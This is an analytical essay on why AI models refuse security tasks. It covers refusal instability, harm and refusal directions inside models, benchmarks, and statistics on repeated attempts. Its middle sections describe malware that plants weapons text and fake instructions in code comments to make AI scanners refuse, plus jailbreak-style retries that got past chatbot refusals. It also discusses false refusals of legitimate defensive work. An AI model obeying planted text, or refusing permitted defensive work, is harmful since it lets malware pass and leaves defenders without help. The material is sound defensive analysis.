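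In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested context that, unlike the context described so far, has no connection with the request. They surrounded harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a standard set covering things like fraud and disinformation, with up to 200,000 tokens of padding, and left the tasks themselves unchanged. The padding was random tokens, passages of fiction, articles on a related subject, or descriptions of other tasks.

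With random padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate started at about 80% and fell to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only to half the starting rate according to its results section. GPT-5 refused most requests throughout. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often at first, then more often as it approached its context limit.

But long padding made the models worse at everything. By 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast could no longer do even the harmless versions of the tasks, so its lower refusal rate was of little use to an attacker. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that some of the extra refusals in other models had causes other than safety training. A confused model may say it can't help, and the outside service they used to reach three of the four models may have had its own filters. They tested no Claude models and no padding made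 of code. The experiment shows that irrelevant text can greatly raise or lower refusal rates, but it doesn't show that a stray folder in a software project would do so.

### Harm and refusal inside the model

If the words and files around a task can change whether a model refuses without changing its assessment of the task, then refusal and assessment should be partly separate inside the model. Researchers can look for this separation in open-weight models. As a model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers average these over many harmful requests, do the same for many harmless ones, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is a "direction", a pattern that is stronger when the model processes something harmful. The same method can give a direction for refusal.

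*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues, found that a model's activations at the last token of the user's request grouped requests by whether they were harmful. A few tokens later, just before the reply, the activations grouped requests by whether the model was going to refuse. The two groupings differed when the model made a mistake, so a harmless request that the model refused could still be grouped with the harmless ones at the earlier token.

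To check that the harm direction represented harm, the researchers artificially strengthened each direction while the model read a harmless request, and asked it whether the request could cause harm. Strengthening the harm direction changed the model's answer from no to yes, while strengthening the refusal direction generally left it at no. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* therefore offers a plausible mechanism for false refusals, in which something in the context activates the refusal direction without changing the model's estimate of harm.

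*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a similar split in a multilingual model. The model detected harm in much the same way in English and several Indian languages, but refused unevenly across them. The internal change that came with a refusal was almost unrelated to the model's internal pattern for harm. The language of a request doesn't affect how dangerous it is, so this is a fairly clear case of refusals following the wording of a request rather than the task.

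The wording of a request seems to affect the model's estimate of harm as well as its decision to refuse. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, repeated the work on fifteen open models and confirmed that the two patterns are largely separate. But the harm pattern became less accurate when they reworded the requests. In every model, a simple classifier based on which words a request contained ranked harm better than the detector that Zhao and colleagues had built from the pattern.

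Mishra and colleagues also found that searching for set phrases misses some refusals, because models hedge, give a sanitised answer or decline in unusual words. In Scale AI's study, the search counted too many refusals, so refusal rates based on this method could be too high or too low.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examined how much of a model's understanding affects its decision to refuse. The study used 42 pairs of closely matched requests and swapped parts of the model's internal state between the two requests in each pair to see which parts carried the refusal. In OLMo-3, a small open model, refusal depended on a narrow signal of harm, and most of the moral content that the model used to judge right and wrong had little effect. Llama seemed to draw on broader moral content, and the result for Qwen was unclear. In GPT-OSS, which reasons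 in writing before it answers, that reasoning could turn a refusal into an acceptance or the reverse.

If something similar holds in security work, a model might infer from a project's files that the user owns the code and still refuse, because ownership doesn't affect its decision. This is a guess, since Reblitz-Richardson tested moral judgement rather than ownership, and used models far smaller than the ones security teams use.

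### When context ought to change the answer

Context can be a good reason for a model to help or refuse. Breaking into a login page may be ordinary paid work or a crime, depending on who owns the page and whether they agreed to the test. A model that looked only at the task would have to help both the hired tester and the criminal, or refuse both.

Models can make good use of such facts when they are stated clearly. *SudoBench* (2026) tests whether agents respect signs of authorisation, such as a list of the permissions a caller holds. It sampled 500 cases in which a model had correctly refused, and used Claude Opus 4.7 to classify the reasons given. In 71.8% the model had cited the authorisation signals, in 10.0% it had given an unrelated reason or none that mentioned authorisation, and 18.2% were unclear. Claude saw at most 250 characters of each refusal, and a model's stated reason is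 not always the real cause. Few repositories contain anything as explicit as a list of permissions. Still, the results are decent evidence that refusals can depend on the relevant part of the context.

One can make "the right part" more precise. A piece of context is relevant to whether the user is an attacker if attackers and defenders differ in how often they produce it:

odds of an attacker after seeing the context = odds before × P(context | attacker) / P(context | defender)

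If attackers and defenders claim to be authorised equally often, the claim should not change how suspicious a model is. But suppose, with invented numbers, that one user in ten is an attacker, and that 30% of attackers make the claim but only 10% of defenders do. Among users who make it, the odds of being an attacker are then 3 to 9 instead of 1 to 9, so the probability rises from 10% to 25%. A model that became more suspicious would be right about users in general, even though it would be wrong about every student in the competition.

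Campbell and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that models may have learned that people attempting jailbreaks often claim to be authorised. In their data, only about one in eighteen student prompts contained a phrase that counted as such a claim, so real defenders seem to make it rarely. They still regard the effect as a failure, because authorisation in real security work is explicit and checkable, and a model ought to be able to act on it. Both views can be correct. Treating such claims as a warning sign may be reasonable when a model has only the text to go on, and the remedy would then be to give it stronger evidence of authorisation than text.

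A website's address is relevant in the same sense, because most people who name a famous site mean that site. The address is misleading in the unusual case where the site is a copy on the tester's own machine. Jones and colleagues therefore want agents to investigate what is behind an address before deciding whether to refuse. That should remove some false refusals, but the person running the machine controls much of what an agent can check.

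Random padding and the language of a request should have a ratio close to 1, or at least nobody has given a reason to expect otherwise. If changing either one changes whether the model refuses, one of the two responses is a mistake. Cloudflare's .git folder is harder to judge. Cloudflare considered it unrelated to the request, but a project's history names the people who wrote the code, and a model could reasonably consider whether the user is one of them. However, those names are easy to forge, as is anything else in a repository, and malware authors already plant text for AI scanners to read.

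## Can anyone outside predict when a model will refuse?

A security team that plans to use a model needs to know roughly which jobs it will refuse. This is hard to predict because refusals can depend on the files and wording around a task, and identical requests can get different answers. Users also can't see the instructions and filters that a developer puts around its model, and developers change both. Even after a refusal, users may not be able to tell whether it came from the model or a filter.

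### Sending the same request again

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested how much chance affects refusals. He sent each of 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models, 20 times per model, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Temperature sets how random the choice of each token is. At 0 the software always takes the most likely token, and at 1 it follows the model's own probabilities. A seed is the number that starts the random draw. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer.

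The table gives the share of requests for which the label changed at least once.

| Model | Five runs at temperature 0 | Five runs at temperature 1 | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |

A model's replies can vary even at temperature 0, because computers round their arithmetic and the rounding can depend on which other requests the machine is processing in the same batch. Customers of a commercial service cannot control what else is in the batch. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply then differs. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that only 12% to 58% of replies were identical when the researchers repeated their runs at this setting.

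Larsen's percentages somewhat overstate the problem, partly because many of the changes were between a refusal and a partial answer. If partial answers count as refusals, the average share of requests that flipped falls from 24.9% to 11.4%. The labelling was also noisy. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies at temperature 0 to 154 of the requests, and Claude labelled those replies inconsistently for 9 of them. So perhaps one request in ten really moved between a full answer and a partial answer or refusal.

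Stability varied widely by topic. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies had the same label. By that measure, 89% of requests for copyrighted text were unstable, compared with 22% of requests about hacking and none about self-harm. Larsen tested models far smaller than the ones security teams pay for, and used openly harmful requests. Dual-use requests might well be unstable more often, since Larsen found that requests a model answered more often were less stable.

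Arena, a company best known for ranking models by users' votes, has newer results. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026), Arena gave 735 dangerous requests from real conversations to 15 open-weight models, five times each, with the models working as agents on a computer cut off from the internet. On average, the models complied in 15% of runs, and they complied at least once in five tries for 28.8% of requests. They complied less often with cyberattack requests, in 11.6% of runs. The models' compliance rates ranged from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

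MiniMax's figures also show that chance explains only part of the variation. If every request had the same 44.2% chance of success on each try, about 95% of requests (1 − 0.558⁵) would succeed at least once in five tries. If each request always got the same response, the figure would stay at 44.2%. Arena found 68.3%, so the model must respond to many requests in nearly the same way every time, while its responses to others vary. Someone who has already tried a request several times therefore has some evidence about how the next try will go.

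The same may not hold within a single conversation. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes covert tests by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Its investigators asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help with violent acts and with sabotaging infrastructure. All four refused at first, but after less than 12 hours' work on each, the investigators had material that the office considered good enough for planning an attack.

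### How far statistics can get

Since much of the variation is not chance, an outsider can predict some of it. AIMS Lab's *XSTest*, a Stanford page, analyses responses from 81 AI models to 450 prompts, some harmless but dangerous-sounding and some really unsafe. A correct response means helping with the first kind and refusing the second. The analysis uses a Rasch model, a formula from educational testing that gives each AI model one number, θ, for how well it does overall, and each prompt one number, z, for how hard it is:

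P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − z)))

With these numbers fitted to 80% of the responses, the formula predicted the rest with an AUC of 0.90 (guessing gets 0.5), which is very good for such a simple formula. But it needs data on how other models responded to the same prompt, and there is none for prompts about a company's private repository. The prompts in the data are also short questions, without the files and command output that build up during an agent's work.

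Prediction is harder without results from other models. Larsen tried to predict which requests would be unstable from surface features, such as word length and the number of sensitive terms, and got an AUC of 0.73. Requests with obviously harmful words were slightly more stable, and requests of several sentences were slightly less stable. Predictions this accurate would help someone sort a long list of requests by their risk of being unstable, but wouldn't tell them much about any one request.

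### Hidden instructions, thresholds and updates

The company behind a chatbot or coding tool usually puts its own instructions before the user's message. Users rarely see these instructions, and outside testers often leave them out. Neither Larsen's runs nor those behind the XSTest analysis included them, so the results describe a setup that many customers never encounter. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) takes more care, testing a Qwen model on the same 313 prompts with and without a basic safety instruction and reporting the results separately.

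A filter's classifier typically gives each request a score and blocks it if the score is above a threshold, which the developer chooses and users can't see. Suppose that a request to test a login page scores 0.62 and the threshold is 0.60. The user learns only that the service blocked the request, and can't tell how close it came to passing. If the developer raises the threshold to 0.65 the next week, the same request goes through, and the user may credit whatever they changed in the meantime.

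Anyone who had counted Fable 5's refusals in early June would have had to start again when the model returned with a new classifier. Anthropic announced that change, but a developer could adjust a threshold or an instruction without telling anyone. Some services let customers stay on a fixed version of a model, which helps, but the filters in front of it can still change.

An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own machines avoids most of these difficulties. It writes the instructions, decides whether to use a filter, and can repeat a test a month later knowing that nobody has changed the model. Refusals can still vary by chance and with the files and wording around each task.

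### Which layer refused?

To predict refusals, it helps to know whether the last one came from the model itself or from a separate filter. A trained refusal may disappear on a second try, because the model samples a new reply each time. A filter that scores the request will usually give the same request the same score, so retrying rarely helps. A filter that scores the model's reply is less predictable, since the reply may differ. In a chat window, refusals from the model and from a filter can look alike, and researchers can also mistake a service failure for a refusal.

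Software that uses a model through its API, the interface through which programs send it requests, sometimes gets more information about a refusal, such as a code giving the reason. *RefusalBench* used this information when it tested 19 leading models on biology prompts in May 2026. Refusal rates on identical prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high on Anthropic's service as elsewhere, although with so few models the true ratio could be anywhere from about 6 to 78. The same code, which marks a safety-policy decision, accompanied 99.8% of Anthropic's strict refusals. The paper therefore attributes the effect to how people access the model rather than to the model itself.

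If that is right, a refusal rate depends on both the model and how it is accessed. Two teams could use the same model, one through the public service and one through a programme for vetted defenders, and neither team's experience would reliably predict the other's. The biology result is also consistent with what Saebo and colleagues found in security work, where nearly all the refusals by closed models came from the providers' filters.

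### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

The broadest recent attempt to put refusals on a common scale comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and ranks AI models. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), dated 1 December, introduced a Safety Index that combines five tests:

- FORTRESS-AA is adapted from a test by Scale AI. The original, which Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *FORTRESS*, describe, has 500 adversarial prompts written by experts on national security and public safety. Scale Labs explains that each has a harmless counterpart, to catch false refusals.
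- CyberSecEval-AA covers cybersecurity.
- OR-Bench-AA comes from a benchmark of over-refusal, meaning the refusal of harmless requests.
- Iris Safety-AA is another public test.
- AA-Safety-Adversarial is the firm's own, and checks whether refusals hold up against common ways of getting round them.

The score is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers. If the score left out harmless requests, a model that refused everything would get the top score. Artificial Analysis gives more weight to refusing harmful requests because of the kinds of harm involved.

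A weighted mean can hide how often a model refuses harmless requests, which is what a defender most wants to know. In an invented example, refusing harmful requests counts for two thirds of an ordinary weighted average and answering harmless ones counts for one third. A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 90% of harmless ones would score 90, and so would one that refuses 99% and answers 72%. The second would refuse a defender's harmless requests nearly three times as often, so a security team should look at the two rates separately.

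Artificial Analysis also separates refusals by the API from refusals by the model. That matters for comparisons, because the firm tests closed models through their developers' services and open-weight models on its own machines, without safety classifiers. It chose this set-up to match what a motivated person would face, which is sensible, but a gap between a closed and an open model could come from the filters, the training or both.

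Only one of the index's five tests is devoted to cybersecurity, and "offensive cyber" is the only cybersecurity risk it includes so far. Malicious tool calls and attempts to extract a model's safety policy are left for later versions. The index also covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. A company that wants a proof of concept for a bug in its own software has a legitimate use, so the index is of little use for predicting how models will respond to requests like the ones Cloudflare made. The firm's separate Cyber Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in September, does cover finding and fixing vulnerabilities, but it measures how well agents do the work.

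Artificial Analysis relied on industry partners, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Scale AI, to identify the harms of most concern. Several of these companies sell models, evaluations or security products. Starting with undisputed harms probably made it easier for the partners to agree.

### What a run of refusals proves

Suppose a tester sends a harmful request 20 times and the model refuses every time. The model could still have some chance, p, of answering. If the tries are independent, the probability of n refusals in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

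(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Refusals in a row | Rule of three | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 45% |
| 20 | 15% | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Twenty refusals out of twenty are therefore compatible with a model that answers about one time in seven. To show that the answer rate is below one in ten thousand, a tester needs 30,000 refusals in a row. One answer in 300 tries raises the upper bound on the answer rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

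Small tests also miss failures in a predictable way. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* defines a hidden failure as a prompt that produces no harmful answer in the first five tries and at least one in the next 20. A prompt that produces a harmful answer 5% of the time has a 77% chance of producing none in the first five tries and a 64% chance of producing at least one in the next 20, so about half of such prompts would be hidden failures.

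The rule assumes that each try is a random draw from the situations the tester cares about. If someone sends one prompt 300 times in an empty folder, the 1% bound applies only to that prompt in that folder, not to the same request inside a real repository, after an update, or through another route. Sending 300 different prompts once each bounds the average rate for prompts of that sort, but a few of them could still have a high chance of getting an answer.

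*Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) tested slightly altered versions of malicious requests that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o normally refused. Both models refused more than 94% of the altered versions, yet about a third of the original requests had at least one version that got through. Neither model produced executable malware, but requests for some kinds of text, notably ransomware notes, got through more than 20% of the time. Someone who had tested only the malware requests could have calculated a very low upper bound on the failure rate, which would have been far too low for ransomware notes.

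### What an average is good for

Developers can reply that they don't need to predict single answers. They see enormous numbers of requests and can measure refusal rates across all of them. An average over many requests is far steadier than any one reply. If a model refuses 10% of requests, and the requests are independent, a count of n requests will usually give the rate to within

2 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / n)

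For 100 requests that is six percentage points either way, and for a million it is 0.06.

The tests support this. With Llama at temperature 1, Larsen found that a single run disagreed with the majority of five runs for about one request in ten. But in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, where between 1.0% and 4.3% of verdicts flipped from run to run, the flips nearly balanced out, so the paper's main measure moved by only 0.01 to 0.06. The developers' reply is correct but limited, and it means that an average can be reliable even when single answers are unpredictable.

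A model's average refusal rate is enough for many decisions. A company can use it to choose between two models for the same work, notice that an update has made refusals more common, or decide whether to keep a second model ready for jobs the first one refuses. If a team runs 500 jobs a week and the model refuses 4% of them on average, the team can expect about 20 refusals a week, usually between 11 and 29, which is good enough for planning staff time.

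But an average refusal rate is useful to a security team only if it comes from similar work. In Scale AI's study, the models refused none of the students' prompts about logs but more than two in five of those about hardening. A developer's average over all its customers could mislead a particular team in the same way. It would also include all refusals, while the team wants to know how many are false. The developer can't work that out without knowing who was asking and why.

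A team responding to a break-in also can't use an average to predict whether its next request will succeed. A 4% refusal rate could mean that every job has a 4% chance of refusal, in which case a second try will nearly always work. It could also mean that the model always refuses 4% of jobs and never refuses the rest. If analysing live malware is among that 4%, the team needs another tool, and it would be better to find that out before a break-in by testing the model on its own incident work.

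An average refusal rate over ordinary traffic is least useful for judging misuse, because attackers choose what to ask. A model could refuse 99.9% of harmful requests and still answer one kind every time. To rule that out, a developer has to search for harmful requests that the model answers.

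## Text in code that makes an AI scanner refuse

Outsiders can't predict most refusals, but they can deliberately trigger one by showing a model text it will almost certainly decline to discuss. In 2026, malware authors began putting such text in their code to keep AI scanners from analyzing it.

Many development teams now have a language model read unfamiliar code before they trust it. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes the usual setup, in which the scanner's instructions tell the model to act as a malware analyst and the software pastes the suspect file in after them. The model reads both as one text and can't reliably tell where the instructions end and the file begins. An attacker can therefore change what the model does by putting text in the file, a technique called prompt injection.

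Attackers have mostly used prompt injection to tell the model to report a malicious file as harmless. More recently, they have tried to make the model refuse to analyze the file. The attacker adds a passage on a forbidden subject, and the model or its safety classifier declines to continue, so the malicious code goes unread. If the scanning software treats "no answer" as "nothing found", the file passes.

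### The Hades campaign

Hades is a branch of Shai-Hulud, a family of self-spreading malware that infects the free software packages programmers download and build on. It reached PyPI, the main public library of Python packages, in early June 2026. In the first wave, The Hacker News (2026) counted 37 malicious files across 19 packages, including bramin, coolbox and dynamo-release.

The security company Socket then found 23 more malicious package versions, which it describes in *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers*. Some were infected releases of real bioinformatics packages: embiggen, ensmallen, gpsea, phenopacket-store-toolkit, ppkt2synergy and pyphetools. Others had misspelled names of popular packages, such as rsquests for requests and tlask for Flask, or were disguised as tools for connecting AI models to other software.

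The malware itself was in a JavaScript file called _index.js, which opened with a long comment. Computers skip comments when they run a program, so the text had no effect on the malware. According to Socket, it contained fake system instructions and material likely to trigger a refusal. Schneier (2026) reports in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* that the material was about nuclear and biological weapons. The scrambled malicious code came straight after the comment.

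Once running, the malware collected passwords and access keys for GitHub, PyPI, npm (the JavaScript equivalent of PyPI) and cloud services, along with command histories and the settings of AI coding tools. StepSecurity, another security company, found that the malware could also use stolen access to publish infected versions of more packages. If the owner cancelled a stolen GitHub key, a background program tried to delete the owner's files.

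Unlike Socket, StepSecurity interprets the planted text as an order to ignore the code below it and report the package as clean. The text may have been meant to do both, since Socket also mentions fake instructions. The companies may also have examined different copies, because Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* lists two variants of the file.

Neither Socket nor StepSecurity names a scanner that the text defeated in a real attack. Socket says only that the text can cause refusals or confusion in weak scanning systems. Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* reports that the company quarantined all six packages within 30 minutes of publication. One warning sign was the attackers' unusual use of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, to upload Python packages.

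Socket's own AI scanner caught a package called langchain-core-mcp, but the package didn't include _index.js or its comment, so this doesn't show whether the scanner can work despite the text. A summary of Socket's *Shai-Hulud Descends to Hades* also credits the company's AI detection system with finding the first 37 files. That would be better evidence that an AI scanner can work despite the text, although the system may have reacted to a different file in the package.

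### GuardBreaker

The security company ESET found the same idea in an attack on a target in Ukraine by UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group. The group put a decoy request about building a nuclear weapon in a comment in a VBScript, a small Windows program. The script was meant to download and install MATCHBOIL, a loader (a program that installs further malware) that only this group uses. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker.

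ESET calls the discovery recent but doesn't date the attack. Its article cites Socket's findings on Hades, so the article was published no earlier than June 2026. ESET infers from the comment that UAC-0099 expected the target to have an AI system among its defences. This is plausible, since in other recent attacks the group checked whether analysis tools such as Wireshark were running. But ESET doesn't say that the target had an AI scanner, or that the comment stopped one.

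According to WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists the technique under the name "AI access restriction" among those seen in real attacks.

### JFrog's test

The most direct evidence that planted text can work comes from JFrog, where Cohen is a researcher. His team found an npm package from the Shai-Hulud family whose main file began with text resembling classified documents about weapon systems. They gave the same file to several models, using chatbots, APIs, a coding agent and a copy of a model on their own machine.

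Every Claude set-up blocked the analysis. Gemini's chatbot caught the malware, but a guardrail blocked the response through Gemini's API. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen analysed all the code and pointed out both the planted text and the scrambled code. The blocked models may still have noticed the suspicious code. Cohen's team watched responses appear on the screen and saw one model begin to describe it before a guardrail replaced the partial answer with a refusal.

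Cohen therefore blames a separate safety layer, which fits the evidence that most refusals of security requests to closed models come from providers' filters. He doesn't say how many times the team repeated each test, though, and he warns that results will change as companies adjust their guardrails. The test shows that one file could stop several commercial set-ups in June 2026, but it can't show how often such files get past working scanners, most of which do more than ask a chatbot.

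The position of the text matters only for some scanners. A scanner that submits the whole file at once may get a refusal wherever the text is, because the safety layer assesses all of the input together. An agent that reads the file in order may stop before it reaches any real code if the text comes first, but may already have noticed and reported the malware if the text comes last. Putting the text at the top works against both designs and takes the attacker no extra effort.

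### What planted text doesn't hide

Socket says the trick is not a "magical bypass" for conventional detection. Signature matching searches a file for patterns from known malware. Entropy checks measure how random the data looks, because encrypted or compressed code usually looks more random than ordinary code. Behavioural analysis runs the program in a sealed environment and records what it does. None of these methods depends on what a comment means, so a passage about weapons doesn't stop them.

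A simple rule could flag either of two features of JFrog's sample without a model. The package supposedly contained only type definitions, which describe data and don't need to run anything, yet it ran a script during installation. That script decoded a huge scrambled string and executed the result.

Socket and Zscaler also expect a scanner to be less exposed if it isolates a file's contents from its own instructions. Cohen recommends putting the file in a clearly marked block and telling the model that everything inside is material to analyse. Google Cloud similarly advises security teams doing vulnerability research to treat the codebase itself as untrusted input.

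Isolation should help most against planted orders, such as an instruction to report the file as clean. It may help less against a forced refusal, because Cohen says the safety layer checks the entire input, so it would presumably still detect the forbidden passage inside the marked block. He reports no test of this. Stripping comments before the model reads a file would have removed the text in Hades and GuardBreaker, but a reader of Schneier's blog pointed out that attackers could move such text into variable names, which are harder to remove.

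### Refusals as a clue to vulnerabilities

When code causes a model to refuse, the refusal may reveal something about the code. On 28 October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike proposed using such refusals to find flaws. Its *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* calls the approach Guardrail-Based Vulnerability Discovery. The idea is that guardrails meant to stop models from helping attackers can also point to problems that defenders can interpret and act on.

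In one of Cloudflare's examples, Mythos Preview refused to write an exploit for the memory bugs, and somebody who saw only that refusal would have been right to suspect a flaw. But in the other, the model stopped refusing after staff deleted the .git folder, which left any flaws in the code unchanged.

A refusal's value as a clue depends on how much more often a model refuses when the code is flawed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of a company's 1,000 files have a serious flaw, and that a model refuses to analyse 30% of the flawed files and 10% of the others. It will refuse about 6 flawed files and 98 sound ones. Roughly 5.8% of the refused files have a flaw, compared with 2% of all files, so an analyst who starts with the refusals will find flaws nearly three times as fast as one who picks files at random. But 98 of the 104 refused files are sound, and the model doesn't refuse 14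 of the 20 flawed ones. Refusals would therefore help the analyst decide which files to check first, but they would be too unreliable to justify skipping the rest.

Repeating the analysis might help. The analyst could scan each file ten times and flag those with at least three refusals. If the refusals in this example are independent from one run to the next, that would catch about 12 of the 20 flawed files and wrongly flag about 69 sound ones, so about 15% of the flagged files would be flawed.

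Repeated runs can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time, though. A harmless security tool full of the attack terms that Campbell and colleagues linked to refusals could raise a false alarm on every run. Refusals also don't indicate whether a flaw exists if the model refuses every request for an exploit, as GPT-6 Astra did in Saebo and colleagues' tests, and would do the same for sound code. Those tests used only real vulnerabilities, so they can't measure a false-alarm rate.

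Anyone using the method would also have to test it again on each version of a model. The Next Web's *CrowdStrike put OpenAI in the product and Anthropic at the checkout* describes a test by the consulting firm Booz Allen in which one model refused a task because it lacked credentials, while a version tuned for cybersecurity did the same task. Booz Allen inferred that a refusal in one setting predicts nothing about another. One pair of models is little evidence for such a general claim, but the result is a good reason not to assume that both versions have the same refusal rate.

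A more direct way to find flaws with AI is to ask a model for them and check its answers. CrowdStrike's *Beyond the Model* reports that false positives approached 80% with a generic method and fell to about 20% with the company's own system of checks. CrowdStrike sells security products and has an interest in that comparison. Still, a reported bug normally comes with a location and an explanation that somebody can test, while a refusal may give neither. Refusals seem more useful as an extra reason to inspect a file than as a replacement for asking about flaws directly.

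When a model refuses to scan a package from a stranger, someone may be trying to sabotage the scanner. Security Arsenal, a security vendor, advises defenders to treat refusals as a detection signal, and Cohen regards planted text as evidence against a file whatever the model decides. Planted text is probably a stronger clue than CrowdStrike's, because a legitimate JavaScript library has little reason to open with a passage about nuclear weapons. But the evidence is the passage rather than the refusal, and an ordinary text search may find it without a model.

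### Recording a refusal as "not examined"

Zscaler, Cohen and ESET agree that when a model won't analyse a file, the scanner must not count the refusal as a pass and should send the file for further checks. In practice, this means giving the scanner a third result, "not examined", besides "clean" and "suspicious".

*Beyond Refusal* (2026), a study of models with and without their refusals, shows why the extra category matters by measuring coverage, or whether a model returns a usable answer at all, separately from the quality of the answers it does return. Suppose that attackers publish 100 malicious packages and put refusal-triggering text in 40 of them. If a model refuses those 40 and flags 54 of the other 60, its detection rate is 90% on the packages it analysed but 54% on all 100.

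If the software records refusals as clean, 46 malicious packages get through, 40 of them because of the planted text. If it records refusals as "not examined" and holds those packages back, the attackers gain much less, because the 40 packages still have to get past the other checks. The planted text may also make them easier to catch.

The same result should apply whenever a model hasn't read the whole file. ESET describes an npm package that repeated a stock chatbot phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's context before it reached the malicious script. A cut-off file, a service failure or an answer that stops halfway can also leave the analysis incomplete. The safest rule is for the scanner to pass a file only when a complete analysis has found nothing wrong.

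An obvious next check is to try a second model, since the models responded so differently to JFrog's file. A team could also use a model without refusals. In *Beyond Refusal*, though, the versions with their safety training intact did better on several of the simpler diagnostic tasks, especially when the request used neutral code-review wording. A model stripped of its refusals may therefore read more files but judge some of them less accurately. ESET advises against letting any single model decide that code is safe.

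Holding files back also gives attackers a way to waste defenders' time. They could plant forbidden text in many harmless packages, and ESET warns that attackers may try to push AI systems towards human review because people are slow. Automated checks can handle most of these files, leaving analysts with the unclear ones. Zscaler also recommends a waiting period before anyone installs a newly released package, which gives a team time to examine a refused file before its developers need it.

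## Do refusals hinder attackers more than defenders?

Some attackers plant text in code to make defenders' AI models refuse to help. But most refusals that defenders get are accidental, and attackers get refusals too. Which side loses more depends largely on what each can do after a refusal. Both can ask again, switch to another model or give up.

### Repeated attempts and long jobs

Suppose an attacker needs one answer from a model that refuses 90% of such requests (an invented figure). The chance of getting it depends on why the model refuses and how many tries the attacker gets.

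| How the model refuses | Tries | Chance of at least one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Every try has a 90% chance of refusal | 10 | 65% |
| Half of all tasks always get a refusal, and the other half get one 80% of the time | 10 | 45% |
| Every try has a 90% chance of refusal, and the developer closes the account after three refusals | 3 | 27% |

The calculations are 1 − 0.9¹⁰, ½ × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) and 1 − 0.9³. All three assume that chance alone decides each try, except on tasks the model always refuses.

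The first two models have the same average refusal rate, so a test that sent each request once would score them equally. But an attacker who tries 50 times has a more than 99% chance of succeeding against the first model, while the chance against the second never exceeds 50%, however many times they try. Refusals are useful against an attacker who keeps trying only if the model repeats them every time. In the third case, the model is no stricter than in the first, so the extra protection comes entirely from closing the account. That protection depends on how well the developer can stop people from opening new accounts, because an attacker with four accounts gets twelve tries and a 72% chance of success.

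Real models show both patterns. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused the institute's hacking tasks, mainly those that involved working out what a finished program does. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a few repeat attempts got past these refusals. GPT-6 Astra looks more like a model that always refuses some tasks. It refused all 860 of Saebo and colleagues' requests for proofs of concept and exploits, although they sent each request only once.

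A similar calculation applies to defenders who use AI agents for long jobs. If an agent has to complete 20 steps and the model wrongly refuses each one 3% of the time, the agent finishes the job with probability 0.97²⁰, or 54%. This assumes that the refusals are independent and that a single one ends the run. Letting the agent retry each refused step once would raise the probability to 98% if the refusals are due to chance, but it wouldn't help if the model always refuses the same steps.

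A small refusal rate per step can therefore lead to a large refusal rate per job. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long jobs. If each job had 20 steps, a refusal rate of about 2.1% per step would explain the 35%.

Long jobs are even harder for an attacker whose requests are refused nine times in ten. With ten tries at each of 20 steps, the attacker would finish about one attack in 5,000. With unlimited tries, the attacker would eventually finish, but would need about 200 requests, of which about 180 would be refused. The defender's agent, if it kept retrying, would average less than one refusal per job, so a monitoring team could easily tell the two accounts apart.

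However, closing accounts after three refusals would be a poor way to do this. If refusals added up across jobs, the defender's account would more likely than not be closed by the end of the fifth job. The developer would also have to consider what the refused requests were about.

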